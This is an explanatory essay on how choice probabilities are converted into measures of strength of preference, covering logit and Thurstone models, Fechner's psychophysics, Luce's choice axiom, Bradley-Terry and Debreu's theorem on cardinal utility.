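# Choice probabilities as measures of strength of preference

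## What does it mean to read choice frequency as strength of preference?

People often choose differently when they face the same choice again. Strzalecki reports in *Stochastic Choice Theory* that the share of reversed choices is substantial whether the trials are minutes or days apart. Many models in economics and psychology use this inconsistency by converting how often a person picks one option over another into a measure of how much more she values it. Engineers make the same conversion when they train language models on human comparisons.

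Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee nine times in ten, and an apple over a pear six times in ten. On the most common model, her preference for tea over coffee is about 5.4 times as strong as her preference for apples over pears. How well her choices support that conclusion depends on what "strong" means and on why her choices vary.

### From frequencies to utility gaps

The choice probability P(a,b) is the chance that a person picks a over b when she faces the same choice repeatedly. The choice frequency is the share of occasions on which she picked a, and it estimates the probability. Ten choices give a poor estimate. A person whose probability was 0.75 for both pairs would have, for each pair, about a 24 per cent chance of picking her favourite at least nine times in ten, and about a 22 per cent chance of picking it six times or fewer. We therefore assume that the woman with the tea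 chose many times from each pair, so that 0.9 and 0.6 are close to her probabilities.

Probabilities are only one way of describing someone who wavers. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak went through the alternatives in an early paper on the subject. As Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, observed, one could call every reversal a mistake, or insist that a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes are different options. One could also treat each reversal as a sign of indifference, though they expected that this would make indifference "all-pervasive". They preferred to build the probabilities into the theory. Their subjects had to pick one option from each pair, so that P(a,b) and P(b,a) add up to 1. (Nobody refused: "All subjects were docile.")

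A person's choices may waver for several reasons. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) mentions noise in how she perceives the options and temporary changes in her tastes. Pooling many people's choices adds variation from disagreement between them, so a population may choose apples 60 per cent of the time even if each person always makes the same choice.

Utility is a number that stands for how much a person values an option. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as utilities of 100, 2 and 1. On a cardinal scale, the ratios of differences matter too, as they do for temperature. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 20 to 25, and it is still twice as large when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit. The utility gap between options a and b is u(a) − u(b), and most of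 the models treat it as the strength of the preference for a over b.

A link function is the curve that turns a utility gap into a choice probability. It gives one half when the gap is zero and rises as the gap grows. The two usual curves are the normal, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, and the logistic, which matches a choice rule of Duncan Luce's. The logistic version, or logit model, is

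P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))/λ)).

Here λ is the noise scale, the size of the random part of choice relative to the units of utility. With a small λ even a slight gap settles the choice nearly every time, and with a very large one the choices approach coin tosses. Turned round, the formula gives

u(a) − u(b) = λ × ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is short for P(a,b).

The odds of choosing a over b are P/(1 − P), and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of those odds. With the noise scale set to 1, the log-odds equals the utility gap.

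| Choice probability | Odds | Utility gap (noise scale 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.73 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 |

A gap of 1 therefore gives a probability of 0.73, and a probability of 0.9 gives a gap of 2.2. The factor of 5.4 is the gap for the drinks divided by the gap for the fruit. It depends on the curve used (the normal curve would make it 5.1) and on λ being the same for both pairs. If the woman's fruit choices were 5.4 times as noisy as her drink choices, two equal gaps would produce these same frequencies.

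### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who reads the two frequencies as strengths of preference may be making any of three claims:

- *Direction*: a choice probability above one half shows that she prefers the option she picks more often.
- *Order*: a higher choice probability shows a stronger preference.
- *Size*: the transformed probability, such as the log-odds, measures how large the utility gap is.

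The direction claim needs only an ordinal scale. Ryan (2019) calls a function a weak utility if it ranks options by majority choice, so that a gets a higher number than b exactly when P(a,b) is above one half. In a weak utility model, such a function exists, but the distances between its values have no meaning.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that a choice probability above one half does not establish which option has the higher utility unless one restricts the shape of the noise. Suppose that on six days in ten the apple is worth 1 unit more to the woman than the pear, and that on the other four days the pear is worth 4 units more. She picks the apple 60 per cent of the time, but the average gap is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, in favour of the pear. Such cases cannot arise if the noise is symmetric around zero, as it is with the logistic and normal curves. One can also avoid the problem by defining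 preference in terms of choice probability. Davidson and Marschak call a "stochastically preferred" to b whenever P(a,b) lies between one half and 1. The option chosen more often is then preferred by definition, but it need not have the higher average utility.

The order claim belongs to the strong utility model, in which the choice probability is an increasing function of the utility gap alone. As Davidson and Marschak define it, a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when the utility gap between a and b is at least as large as the gap between c and d. Many writers call such models Fechnerian, after Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics (the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli). In *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) start from the premise that people are more likely to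 choose what they prefer more strongly, and prove that the direction claim follows. If the strength of a over b is positive, it exceeds the strength of b over a, which is its negative. So P(a,b) exceeds P(b,a), and since the two add up to 1, P(a,b) is above one half.

The usual explanation for why choice frequency reflects strength of preference is that close options are harder to tell apart. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a person who picks one of four QR codes and receives a euro for every black square in it. The codes contain 229, 242, 232 and 248 black squares. Given unlimited time, she counts the squares and always picks the code with 248, so her choices reveal the ranking of the codes but not the distances between them. Given a few seconds, she can only sample some squares from each code,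 and she makes more mistakes between 242 and 248 than between 229 and 248. Her mistakes therefore give an observer information about how far apart the codes are that her error-free choices do not.

That account assumes that errors become rarer as the gap widens, but they may not. In what Cavagnaro and Regenwetter call a constant error model, a person picks the worse option with the same probability whatever the gap. With an error rate of 0.1, she chooses the option she prefers nine times in ten, whether she likes it slightly better or vastly better. The woman's frequencies of 0.9 and 0.6 rule out a single error rate for both pairs, but she could have one rate for drinks and another for fruit, perhaps because she chooses fruit in a hurry. The frequencies would then show which option she prefers in each pair, but not which preference is stronger.

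Where the order claim does hold, it yields information that a ranking of the options lacks. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter imagine shoppers who can get one of three promotions with a new computer: a 10 per cent chance of $100, a 50 per cent chance of $40, or a sure $25. Two of the shoppers both rank the sure $25 first and the 10 per cent chance last. They differ in their attitude to risk, which changes the gaps:

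| Shopper | Gap, $40 gamble over $100 gamble | Gap, sure $25 over $40 gamble |
|---|---|---|
| A (risk seeking) | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| B (risk averse) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| C (risk averse) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Shopper A will choose more consistently between the two gambles than between the $40 gamble and the sure sum, and shopper B will do the reverse. With enough data, we can tell A from B by the order of their choice probabilities, even though they rank the options identically. We cannot tell A from C this way, because C's gaps fall in the same order as A's despite C's opposite attitude to risk.

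To tell A from C, an analyst has to make the size claim and commit to a particular curve. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter warn that a fitted normal curve may then produce a very tight confidence interval for the shopper's attitude to risk that reflects sampling error but not doubt about the curve. The size claim has testable consequences because gaps have to add up. If the woman also chose coffee over cocoa six times in ten, the logistic curve would add that gap of 0.41 to the 2.2 between tea and coffee, putting tea about 2.6 above cocoa. She should then choose tea over cocoa 93 per cent of the time. The normal curve predicts 94 per cent, and it would take several thousand choices to tell the two predictions apart.

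### What else could strength of preference mean?

This leaves open what the frequencies are supposed to measure. *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (Gerasimou, 2019) lists choice probabilities among several observations that could define a comparison of strengths, including survey answers, willingness to pay, response times, physical effort and neural activity. Four candidates matter most here, and each could give a different comparison from the frequencies.

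The first is willingness to pay, the money someone would give up to have one option instead of another. Money is a convenient unit, but the same sum can matter more to one person than to another. Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, gives the example of football fans who want tickets to World Cup matches. One fan values three tickets at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, and another values them at $100, $40 and $20. The first fan would pay $500 to move from the second-best match to the best, and the other would pay $60, but that may only be because the first fan is richer. The comparison reverses when each amount is measured against what the same fan would pay to move from the third-best match to the second-best, because $500 is less than the first fan's $700, while $60 is three times the second fan's $20.

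Another measure uses choices under risk. Suppose a person prefers a to b and b to c, and an experimenter finds the lottery between a and c that she considers exactly as good as getting b for certain. If that lottery gives an 80 per cent chance of a, then b is 80 per cent of the way from c to a on her utility scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained cardinal utilities this way in the 1940s. Gerasimou repeats a long-standing objection that such numbers mix strength of preference with attitude to risk. A person who dislikes gambling will demand a high chance of a in exchange for b even if she likes b only moderately.

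Strength may instead be something a person feels and can report, for instance on a scale from 0 to 10. The report measures the feeling only indirectly and can depend on the scale. Gerasimou cites voting experiments by Baujard and colleagues in which rating candidates on different numerical scales gave results that were not equivalent.

Gerasimou's own proposal requires less than any of these. A parent may be able to say that she prefers School A to School B more than she prefers School C to School D, without being able to say how much more. Such a ranking of intensities is itself ordinal. Gerasimou illustrates this with an image borrowed from cognitive psychology, a pan balance that tips towards the heavier object but does not show its weight.

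A ranking of this kind need not fit any set of utilities. Suppose the parent prefers school A to B, B to C, and C to D. She feels that the step from B to A is larger than the step from C to B, which is larger than the step from D to C. But she also feels that moving from D to B is a bigger improvement than moving from C to A. No utility gaps can reproduce this, because both moves include the step from C to B, and the other step in the move from C to A (B to A) is larger than the other step in the move from D to B (D to C). Gerasimou considers such orderings perfectly reasonable, while others might think the parent has made a mistake. If he is right, people can have stronger and weaker preferences without having any utility gaps for a link function to recover.

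### Definition, evidence or convention

There remain three ways to understand the step from frequency to strength, and the mathematics is compatible with all of them.

Choice frequency may define strength of preference. A woman would then prefer tea to coffee more strongly than apples to pears if she chose tea over coffee more reliably than apples over pears, and no further fact could show the comparison to be wrong. If she would pay more to keep her apple than to keep her tea, willingness to pay would be measuring something other than strength of preference. This definition suits the project of deriving a cardinal scale from choices alone, which *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant 2018) attributes to Marschak.

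Frequency may instead be evidence of strength. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter start with strength of preference and derive choice probabilities from it, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the inference from choices to strength a "key revelation assumption". Such an assumption could be false. Testing it would require some other sign of strength, such as those on Gerasimou's list, and a reason to trust that sign.

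Or the scale may be a convention. A gap of 2.2 is then a probability of 0.9 written in other units, which are useful because gaps expressed in them can be added to predict choices that nobody has observed yet. That is enough for an analyst who only wants to forecast what the woman will have for breakfast, but he could not use the number to work out whether she would mind more if the tea or the apples ran out.

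## How did psychologists come to measure value by how often people choose?

The method began with experiments on how people perceive weights, lights and tones. In *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860), Gustav Fechner tried to measure sensation. An experimenter can't measure a feeling of heaviness directly, but can measure how much heavier a weight has to be before a person notices. Fechner turned such findings into a scale. Louis Thurstone applied a similar idea to judgments of handwriting and crimes in the 1920s, and in 1959 Duncan Luce reached almost the same formula from an axiom about choice that did not mention sensation.

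### Counting noticeable steps

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person detects with some fixed reliability, such as 75 per cent of the time, so it is defined by frequency. Someone who compares a 100-gram weight with a barely heavier one will pick the heavier one only slightly more than half the time. That frequency rises as the second weight gets heavier, and the experimenter chooses the frequency at which to call the difference noticeable.

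Ernst Weber had found that the just-noticeable difference is a roughly constant fraction of the starting weight. Suppose the fraction is 2 per cent. The first step up from 100 grams is then 102 grams, the next is 104.04, and about 35 steps lead to 200 grams. Another 35 lead from 200 to 400, although that stretch covers twice as many grams. In general, if c is Weber's fraction,

number of steps from a to b = ln(b/a) / ln(1 + c).

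If every step adds the same amount of sensation, sensation grows with the logarithm of the weight, and the move from 100 to 200 grams feels as large as the move from 200 to 400. Psychologists later named this assumption, that differences people detect equally often are equal in sensation, "Fechner's postulate". Weber's law does not imply it, because a 2 per cent increase might always be just noticeable and still feel larger at 400 grams than at 100.

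In the textbook account, Fechner treated the just-noticeable difference as infinitely small and solved a differential equation. The physicist Adolf Elsas objected in 1886 that the resulting formula contradicts its starting postulate that each noticeable step adds one unit of sensation, because it gives each step slightly less than one unit. The shortfall is about 1 per cent when the Weber fraction is 2 per cent, and about 11 per cent when it is 25 per cent.

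Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, reply that the critics had misread the derivation. On their reconstruction, Fechner began with the principle that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio. He also took felt differences to add up, so that the difference between a and c is the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c. If F is the function that turns ratios into felt differences, then

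F(b/a) + F(c/b) = F(c/a).

F has to turn multiplication into addition, and the only well-behaved functions that do so are multiples of the logarithm. This argument doesn't use just-noticeable differences. If Weber's law also holds, it follows that the noticeable steps are equal. Counting steps then measures sensation approximately, and the approximation improves as the experimenter makes the steps smaller, for example by requiring 55 per cent reliability instead of 75.

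This repairs the mathematics but does not show that felt differences depend on ratios. Dzhafarov and Colonius ask why one should not start from differences between the stimuli, or between their square roots. They see Fechner's lasting contribution as a more general procedure. Fechner fitted a normal curve to how often people judged one stimulus greater than another. The steepness of that curve where the two stimuli are equal measures how sensitive a person is at that point. Adding up the sensitivities from a to b gives the distance between them.

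That sum uses only the frequencies for neighbouring stimuli. A strong utility model also requires a single curve that turns every gap, small or large, into a choice probability. Dzhafarov and Colonius write that Luce and others recast Fechner's theory around 1960 as the search for such a curve, but one can add up sensitivities even where no such curve exists. Calling strong utility models "Fechnerian" therefore attributes to Fechner a stronger assumption than his procedure needs.

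### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

No series of barely distinguishable drinks connects coffee to tea, so anyone who wants to place both on a scale has to estimate the larger distance between them directly from how often people choose one over the other. Educational psychologists were already measuring differences this way. Edward Thorndike had built scales of handwriting on the rule that differences noticed equally often are equal, and Thurstone set out to discover when that rule holds.

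He began with the observation that the same specimen of handwriting does not look equally good to a judge on every occasion. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), called the judge's momentary reaction a "discriminal process" and left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The law follows in four steps:

1. The momentary value of option 1 varies normally around an average S₁, with standard deviation σ₁. The value of option 2 varies around S₂ with standard deviation σ₂.
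2. On each occasion the judge picks the option whose momentary value is higher.
3. The difference between the two values is then also normal. Its average is S₁ − S₂ and its variance is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂, where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations.
4. The judge picks option 1 whenever this difference is positive. How often that happens depends only on how many standard deviations the average difference lies above zero.

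Tables of the normal curve give that number of standard deviations, the normal deviate, for any proportion. It is 0 for a proportion of 0.5, 0.25 for 0.6 and 1.28 for 0.9. Writing x₁₂ for the deviate of the proportion of choices of option 1 over option 2, we get Thurstone's law:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

In this form the law has too many unknowns, since every pair could have its own correlation. Even with one correlation for all pairs, the judge must compare at least five options before the proportions (ten of them) outnumber the unknowns (nine). Thurstone therefore listed five cases, each simpler than the one before. In Case V all the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is zero, so the square root becomes σ√2. With σ as the unit of measurement,

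S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂.

The gap is now the normal deviate times a constant. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling". Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that Case V does not need the assumption of zero correlation, because a correlation shared by all pairs changes only the unit of the scale.

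The assumption of equal standard deviations matters much more. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone imagined three specimens, A, B and C, in increasing order of quality. Judges disagree more about the better specimens, so the standard deviation for B is one and a half times that for A, and the standard deviation for C is one and a half times that for B. B's average is one of A's standard deviations above A's average, and C's is one of B's standard deviations above B's. Judges then prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71 per cent of the time, but the second gap is one and a half times the first. Thorndike's rule is therefore valid only if judges disagree equally about the specimens.

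The woman with the hot drinks provides a small worked example. She chose tea over coffee 90 per cent of the time, and we now suppose that she chose coffee over cocoa 60 per cent of the time and tea over cocoa 92 per cent. Case V converts these proportions into gaps, placing tea 1.81 above coffee and coffee 0.36 above cocoa. Those two gaps add up to 2.17, but the direct comparison of tea with cocoa gives 1.99. Thurstone dealt with such mismatches by combining all the comparisons. For each drink, we average its deviates against all three drinks, counting 0 for the drink against itself, and multiply by 1.4142. With cocoa set at zero, coffee comes out at 0.30 and tea at 2.05.

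| Pair | Observed proportion | Normal deviate | Gap from this pair alone | Gap on the combined scale | Proportion the scale predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.81 | 1.75 | 0.89 |
| Coffee over cocoa | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Tea over cocoa | 0.92 | 1.41 | 1.99 | 2.05 | 0.93 |

With three proportions and only two gaps to estimate, there is one check on the fit. The predictions miss by at most two percentage points, which would be a good result unless she had made several thousand choices. Thurstone also warned against giving all the proportions equal weight. With 100 choices per pair, the standard error of the deviate is about 0.13 for a proportion of 0.55 and 0.37 for one of 0.99.

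Thurstone denied that the normal curve was an assumption about the mind, at least for a single judge. He considered the scale "an artificial construct" and defined it as the spacing that makes the fluctuations normal. The definition still has testable consequences, because a spacing that makes the fluctuations of one specimen normal must do the same for the others.

### From weights to crimes

Thurstone put the method to work on moral opinion in the same year. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offences, among them vagrancy, smuggling, perjury, kidnapping and homicide. The list paired each offence with every other, which made 171 pairs. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair, and had to guess if the two seemed equal. (In preliminary trials some students had not known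 what some of the offences were, so everyone received a sheet of definitions.)

Thurstone argued for reading the votes as distances with an example much like that of the tea and the apples. Suppose nine judges in ten consider crime A worse than crime B, while only 55 per cent consider B worse than C. Thurstone concluded that A and B are much further apart in seriousness than B and C, and thought common sense would agree. Most people would call murder much more serious than smuggling, but would see little difference between smuggling and bootlegging.

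These percentages, however, are shares of a group. Thurstone derived his equations for one person who judges each pair several hundred times, then applied them to 266 students who judged each pair once. He called this "a weak point in the argument". Using the equations this way requires the students' opinions about an offence to scatter around a common average much as one person's judgments would. Otherwise, agreement among the students can be mistaken for a large difference between offences. If every student thought burglary very slightly worse than larceny, the vote would be unanimous and the scale would put the two offences far apart.

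Vagrancy ranked as the least serious offence, and Thurstone made it the zero of the scale. All four sex offences on the list ranked above all the property offences. Rape ranked highest, just above homicide, even though 56 per cent of the students had underlined homicide as the more serious when they compared the two directly. The order on the scale differed because it also depended on how the students had compared each of the two with the other 17 offences. Thurstone suggested that the data might be unreliable. With 266 students, a vote of 56 per cent is about two standard errors from an even split, so chance is a possible but weak explanation.

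To test the scale, he used the scale values to predict the votes. He had assumed equal standard deviations when placing the offences, but now he estimated one for each offence. Seduction stood at 2.27 and forgery at 1.56, which implied that 83 per cent of the students would consider seduction worse, and 82 per cent did. Some predictions missed by 6 or 7 points and a few by 8 or 9. The standard error of a proportion from 266 students is at most about 3 points, so the worst misses are near the limit of what chance would produce. The 19 scale values and 19 standard deviations summarise the 171 proportions fairly well, but because the test used the same votes that had produced the scale, it does not show how well the scale would predict new choices.

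The move from weights to crimes had taken away two safeguards. A psychophysicist knows what the weights are in grams and only has to find out how finely people discriminate between them. Thurstone had to estimate both the seriousness of the crimes and the fineness of discrimination from the same votes, which he acknowledged was much harder. An experimenter can also make the noise uniform for weights, but not for essays or crimes. Thurstone noted that careful experimenters used cylinders that looked alike and kept them all at the same temperature, because the subject handled the standard cylinder more often than the others and might otherwise recognize it by its warmth.

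That left internal consistency as the test. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later described his law as "entirely independent of any physical measurement" and its unit as "frankly subjective", but pointed out that the method still provided formal checks. Those checks can show whether the distances between offences add up, but not what quantity the distances measure. The votes might have been just as consistent if the students had responded to how prominently the newspapers covered each offence. A related ambiguity did not trouble Thurstone. In *The Measurement of Psychological Value* he treated the value of an object and people's attitude towards it as the same quantity, so on that view the scale of offences equally describes 266 students in Chicago.

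Thurstone soon tried to measure economic value too, at the suggestion of his colleague Henry Schultz, an economist. In 1930, as Moscati (2004) recounts in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, Thurstone asked a woman to choose between a fixed bundle, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, and more than 200 other combinations. He assumed that her satisfaction from each good rose with the logarithm of its quantity, just as sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus in Fechner's law. He used her choices between hats and shoes and between hats and overcoats to predict her choices between shoes and overcoats, and the predictions were quite good. He took the strength of her preferences from the logarithmic assumption rather than from choice frequencies, and he discounted some anomalous choices to draw smooth curves. Economists at the time were moving towards a purely ordinal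 notion of utility. One critic questioned whether satisfaction could be measured on a cardinal scale, and others objected that the woman's choices were hypothetical. Moscati finds that the experiment had a negligible effect on the theory of demand in the 1930s.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce approached the problem from the other end. Instead of describing what happens in a chooser's head, he proposed a rule that her choice probabilities should obey. Let T be a menu of options and S a smaller menu taken from it. The choice axiom states that, for every option a in S,

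P_S(a) = P_T(a) / (the sum of P_T over all the options in S).

Suppose the woman can have tea, coffee or cocoa, and chooses them with probabilities of 0.844, 0.094 and 0.062. If the café runs out of cocoa, the axiom requires her to choose tea with probability 0.844/(0.844 + 0.094) = 0.9. Tea is still nine times as likely as coffee, because under the axiom dropping an option leaves the odds between the remaining ones unchanged.

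Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, explain Luce's argument. A person may choose in two stages, first narrowing the menu to a few options and then picking one. Luce thought that for a simple decision, the final probability of picking tea, for example, should not depend on which few options the person had narrowed the menu to. He accepted that it might for more complex decisions, and Gerard Debreu soon found a counterexample involving options that closely resemble each other.

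The scale follows quickly. Give each option a number v(a) = k × P_T(a), where k is any positive constant. If we substitute v into the axiom, k cancels and leaves

P_S(a) = v(a) / (the sum of v over all the options in S).

Any other set of numbers that satisfies this equation is a multiple of the first. So v is a ratio scale, like length, on which only the unit is arbitrary. With cocoa at 1, the woman's coffee is at 1.5 and her tea at 13.5. For a menu of two options, the formula becomes

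P(a,b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

Now let u(a) = ln v(a), so that v(a) = e^u(a). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v(a) gives

P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b)))),

which is the logit model with a noise scale of 1. Multiplying every v by a constant adds a constant to every u, and the utility gaps stay the same. One could say that the woman values tea nine times as much as coffee, going by v, or that she values it 2.2 units more, going by u. Both are ways of writing a choice probability of 0.9.

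Others had used the two-option formula long before. Hamilton and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry discovered it independently in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model. When people choose only between pairs, the formula requires the odds of choosing A over C to equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C. Equivalently, the utility gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

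Luce noticed that his predictions for pairs were virtually identical to those of Thurstone's Case V. Yellott's explanation is that if the momentary values in Thurstone's model follow a double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, their differences follow the logistic curve and the model satisfies the choice axiom exactly. Thurstone had chosen the normal curve only provisionally. He had suggested trying other shapes, and thought that proving which one was right might be the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. Yellott says that if Thurstone had tried the double exponential, he would in effect have discovered the choice axiom.

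Yellott proved that choices between pairs cannot single out the double exponential distribution, because other distributions of momentary values give exactly the same pair probabilities. Singling it out requires choices among three options. He also found a condition weaker than Luce's axiom that implies the same distribution within Thurstone's framework. Suppose someone chooses from one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, and then from ten identical servings of each. If her chance of ending up with coffee is always the same in both cases, the fluctuations in value must follow the double exponential distribution.

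Models with quite different mechanisms can also make nearly the same predictions for pairs. In 1969 the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed one in which each option has a threshold, with lower thresholds for better options, and the chooser's level of excitation varies. If the excitation clears only one of the two thresholds, she takes that option. If it clears both, she picks at random, and if it clears neither, she waits for another level of excitation. For choices between pairs, this model is equivalent to a strong utility model with a sharply peaked curve known as the Laplace. Yellott reports that Dawkins's model, Luce's axiom and Case V all fitted Dawkins's extensive data on paired choices very well. The three curves disagree much more about the size of the woman's preferences than about her choices:

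| Curve | Predicted choice of tea over cocoa, given 0.9 for tea over coffee and 0.6 for coffee over cocoa | Tea–coffee gap as a multiple of the apple–pear gap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Thurstone, Case V) | 94 per cent | 5.1 |
| Logistic (Luce, Bradley-Terry) | 93 per cent | 5.4 |
| Laplace (Dawkins) | 92 per cent | 7.2 |

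## When do choice frequencies yield a unique utility scale?

The normal, logistic and Laplace curves can fit the same choices about equally well yet imply different ratios between utility gaps. Using only the order of the choice probabilities avoids the need to choose a curve. A single comparison of two probabilities shows only which gap is larger, but a large enough set of comparisons may also determine how much larger it is. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, gave conditions under which it does.

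### Debreu's theorem

The theorem concerns choices between two options when the person has to pick one of them. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states its two conditions:

- *Quadruple condition*: for any four options, P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) if and only if P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).
- *Solvability*: if P(a,b) ≥ π ≥ P(a,c) for some probability π between 0 and 1, then there is an option e for which P(a,e) = π.

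If both hold, the person's choices fit a strong utility model. Some utility function u gives

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) exactly when P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d).

Davidson and Marschak point out that any other function with this property is a linear transformation of u. An analyst can set the zero and the unit of the scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the choice frequencies determine everything else.

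It is easy to see why utilities require the quadruple condition. Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides of u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), so the two inequalities must be true or false together. Suppose a man chooses between sandwiches, and picks the filling in the row over the filling in the column with these probabilities:

| | Ham | Egg | Tuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
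| Ham | | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Egg | | | 0.60 |

He chooses cheese over ham with probability 0.70 and egg over tuna with probability 0.60, so the utility gap between cheese and ham should be larger than the gap between egg and tuna. Adding the gap between ham and egg to both shows that the gap between cheese and egg should exceed the gap between ham and tuna. But he chooses cheese over egg with probability 0.75 and ham over tuna with probability 0.80. No utilities can produce these probabilities through an increasing link function. The parent's feelings about moves between four schools had the same structure.

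It is harder to show that the two conditions are enough. The approach is to build the utility scale from choices. Suppose a café can put any amount of sugar in a cup of tea, up to two spoonfuls, and the woman tends to like it sweeter. She picks two spoonfuls over none 80 per cent of the time. An experimenter offers her a third cup and varies its sugar. As it gets sweeter, she picks it over the unsweetened cup more often, and picks the two-spoonful cup over it less often. At, say, 0.7 of a spoonful, both probabilities are 67 per cent. That cup is halfway up the utility scale, though it has much less than half the sugar. The experimenter can halve each interval in the same way, to any precision. Coffee has the same utility as whichever cup of tea she picks over it exactly half the time.

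Solvability guarantees that the cups the experimenter needs exist. The quadruple condition ensures that the steps add up. Suppose that P(a,b) = P(a′,b′) and P(b,c) = P(b′,c′), so that two stretches of the scale consist of matching steps. Then:

1. From P(a,b) = P(a′,b′), the quadruple condition gives P(a,a′) = P(b,b′).
2. From P(b,c) = P(b′,c′), it gives P(b,b′) = P(c,c′).
3. So P(a,a′) = P(c,c′), and applying the condition once more gives P(a,c) = P(a′,c′).

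If each step in one interval of the utility scale equals the corresponding step in another, the whole intervals are equal, wherever they lie on the scale. Otherwise, the experimenter could measure the same distance in two ways and get different answers.

Solvability is not necessary for a utility scale. Ryan describes a chooser who picks the better option at least 75 per cent of the time, however small the utility gap, and more often as the gap grows. Her probabilities follow the order of the utility gaps, but no option gives her a probability of 0.6. Davidson and Marschak also assume that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Without this assumption, if someone always takes six cents over five and always takes a fortune over nothing, both choices would have probability 1 and the two utility gaps would count as equal.

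### Strong stochastic transitivity

Testing the quadruple condition normally requires four options, but it has a consequence for three. An option offered against itself counts as a probability of one half, so if we set d equal to c, the condition implies that whenever P(a,b) ≥ 1/2, P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c). An option that wins at least half the time against another should do at least as well as that other option against any third. Davidson and Marschak prove that this is the same as strong stochastic transitivity:

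whenever P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, P(a,c) is at least as large as the larger of them.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that P(a,c) ≥ 1/2 when P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2. If a woman chooses tea over coffee 90 per cent of the time and coffee over cocoa 60 per cent, the weak version requires her to choose tea over cocoa at least half the time. The strong version requires at least 90 per cent, the larger of the two frequencies. The logistic curve predicts about 93 per cent.

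A violation of strong transitivity rules out every strong utility model, whatever its curve. With exactly three options, probabilities that satisfy strong transitivity always fit some set of utilities, but with four they may not. No utility scale fits the man's choices among the four sandwiches, even though every set of three satisfies strong transitivity.

Ryan shows that strong transitivity does not imply the quadruple condition even with a continuous range of options. In his example, a person picks the better option more reliably as the difference between the options grows, but never more than 75 per cent of the time. Her choices satisfy strong transitivity and solvability. But she may choose each of two excellent options over a poor one 75 per cent of the time even though she prefers one of the excellent options to the other, which the quadruple condition forbids. For lotteries, Ryan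 proves that strong transitivity can replace the quadruple condition if mixing four lotteries with the same fifth lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the order of two choice probabilities.

### Few options, many scales

Now suppose the man with the sandwiches chooses cheese over egg 82 per cent of the time instead of 75. A utility scale then exists, but it is far from unique. Both of these put all six probabilities in the right order:

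| | Cheese | Ham | Egg | Tuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Second scale | 10.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 |

The cheese–ham gap is 1.7 times the egg–tuna gap on the first scale and five times that gap on the second. Luce observed in 1959 that many different scales fit the same choices when the options are discrete.

Adding options narrows the range of possible utility scales. With only cheese, ham and egg, the cheese–ham gap could be any multiple of the ham–egg gap greater than one. Adding tuna sets an upper limit. The man chooses ham over tuna (0.80) more reliably than cheese over ham (0.70), so the ham–egg and egg–tuna gaps together exceed the cheese–ham gap. The egg–tuna gap is smaller than the ham–egg gap, so the cheese–ham gap must be less than twice the ham–egg gap. Each further filling may tighten the limits, and the continuous range of sweetened teas tightens them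 until only one ratio is possible.

A second difficulty is that the quadruple condition doesn't guarantee that a scale exists when the set of options is small. For a known, finite number of options, Davidson and Marschak recommend writing down the inequalities between utility differences that the probabilities imply and checking whether any utilities satisfy them all.

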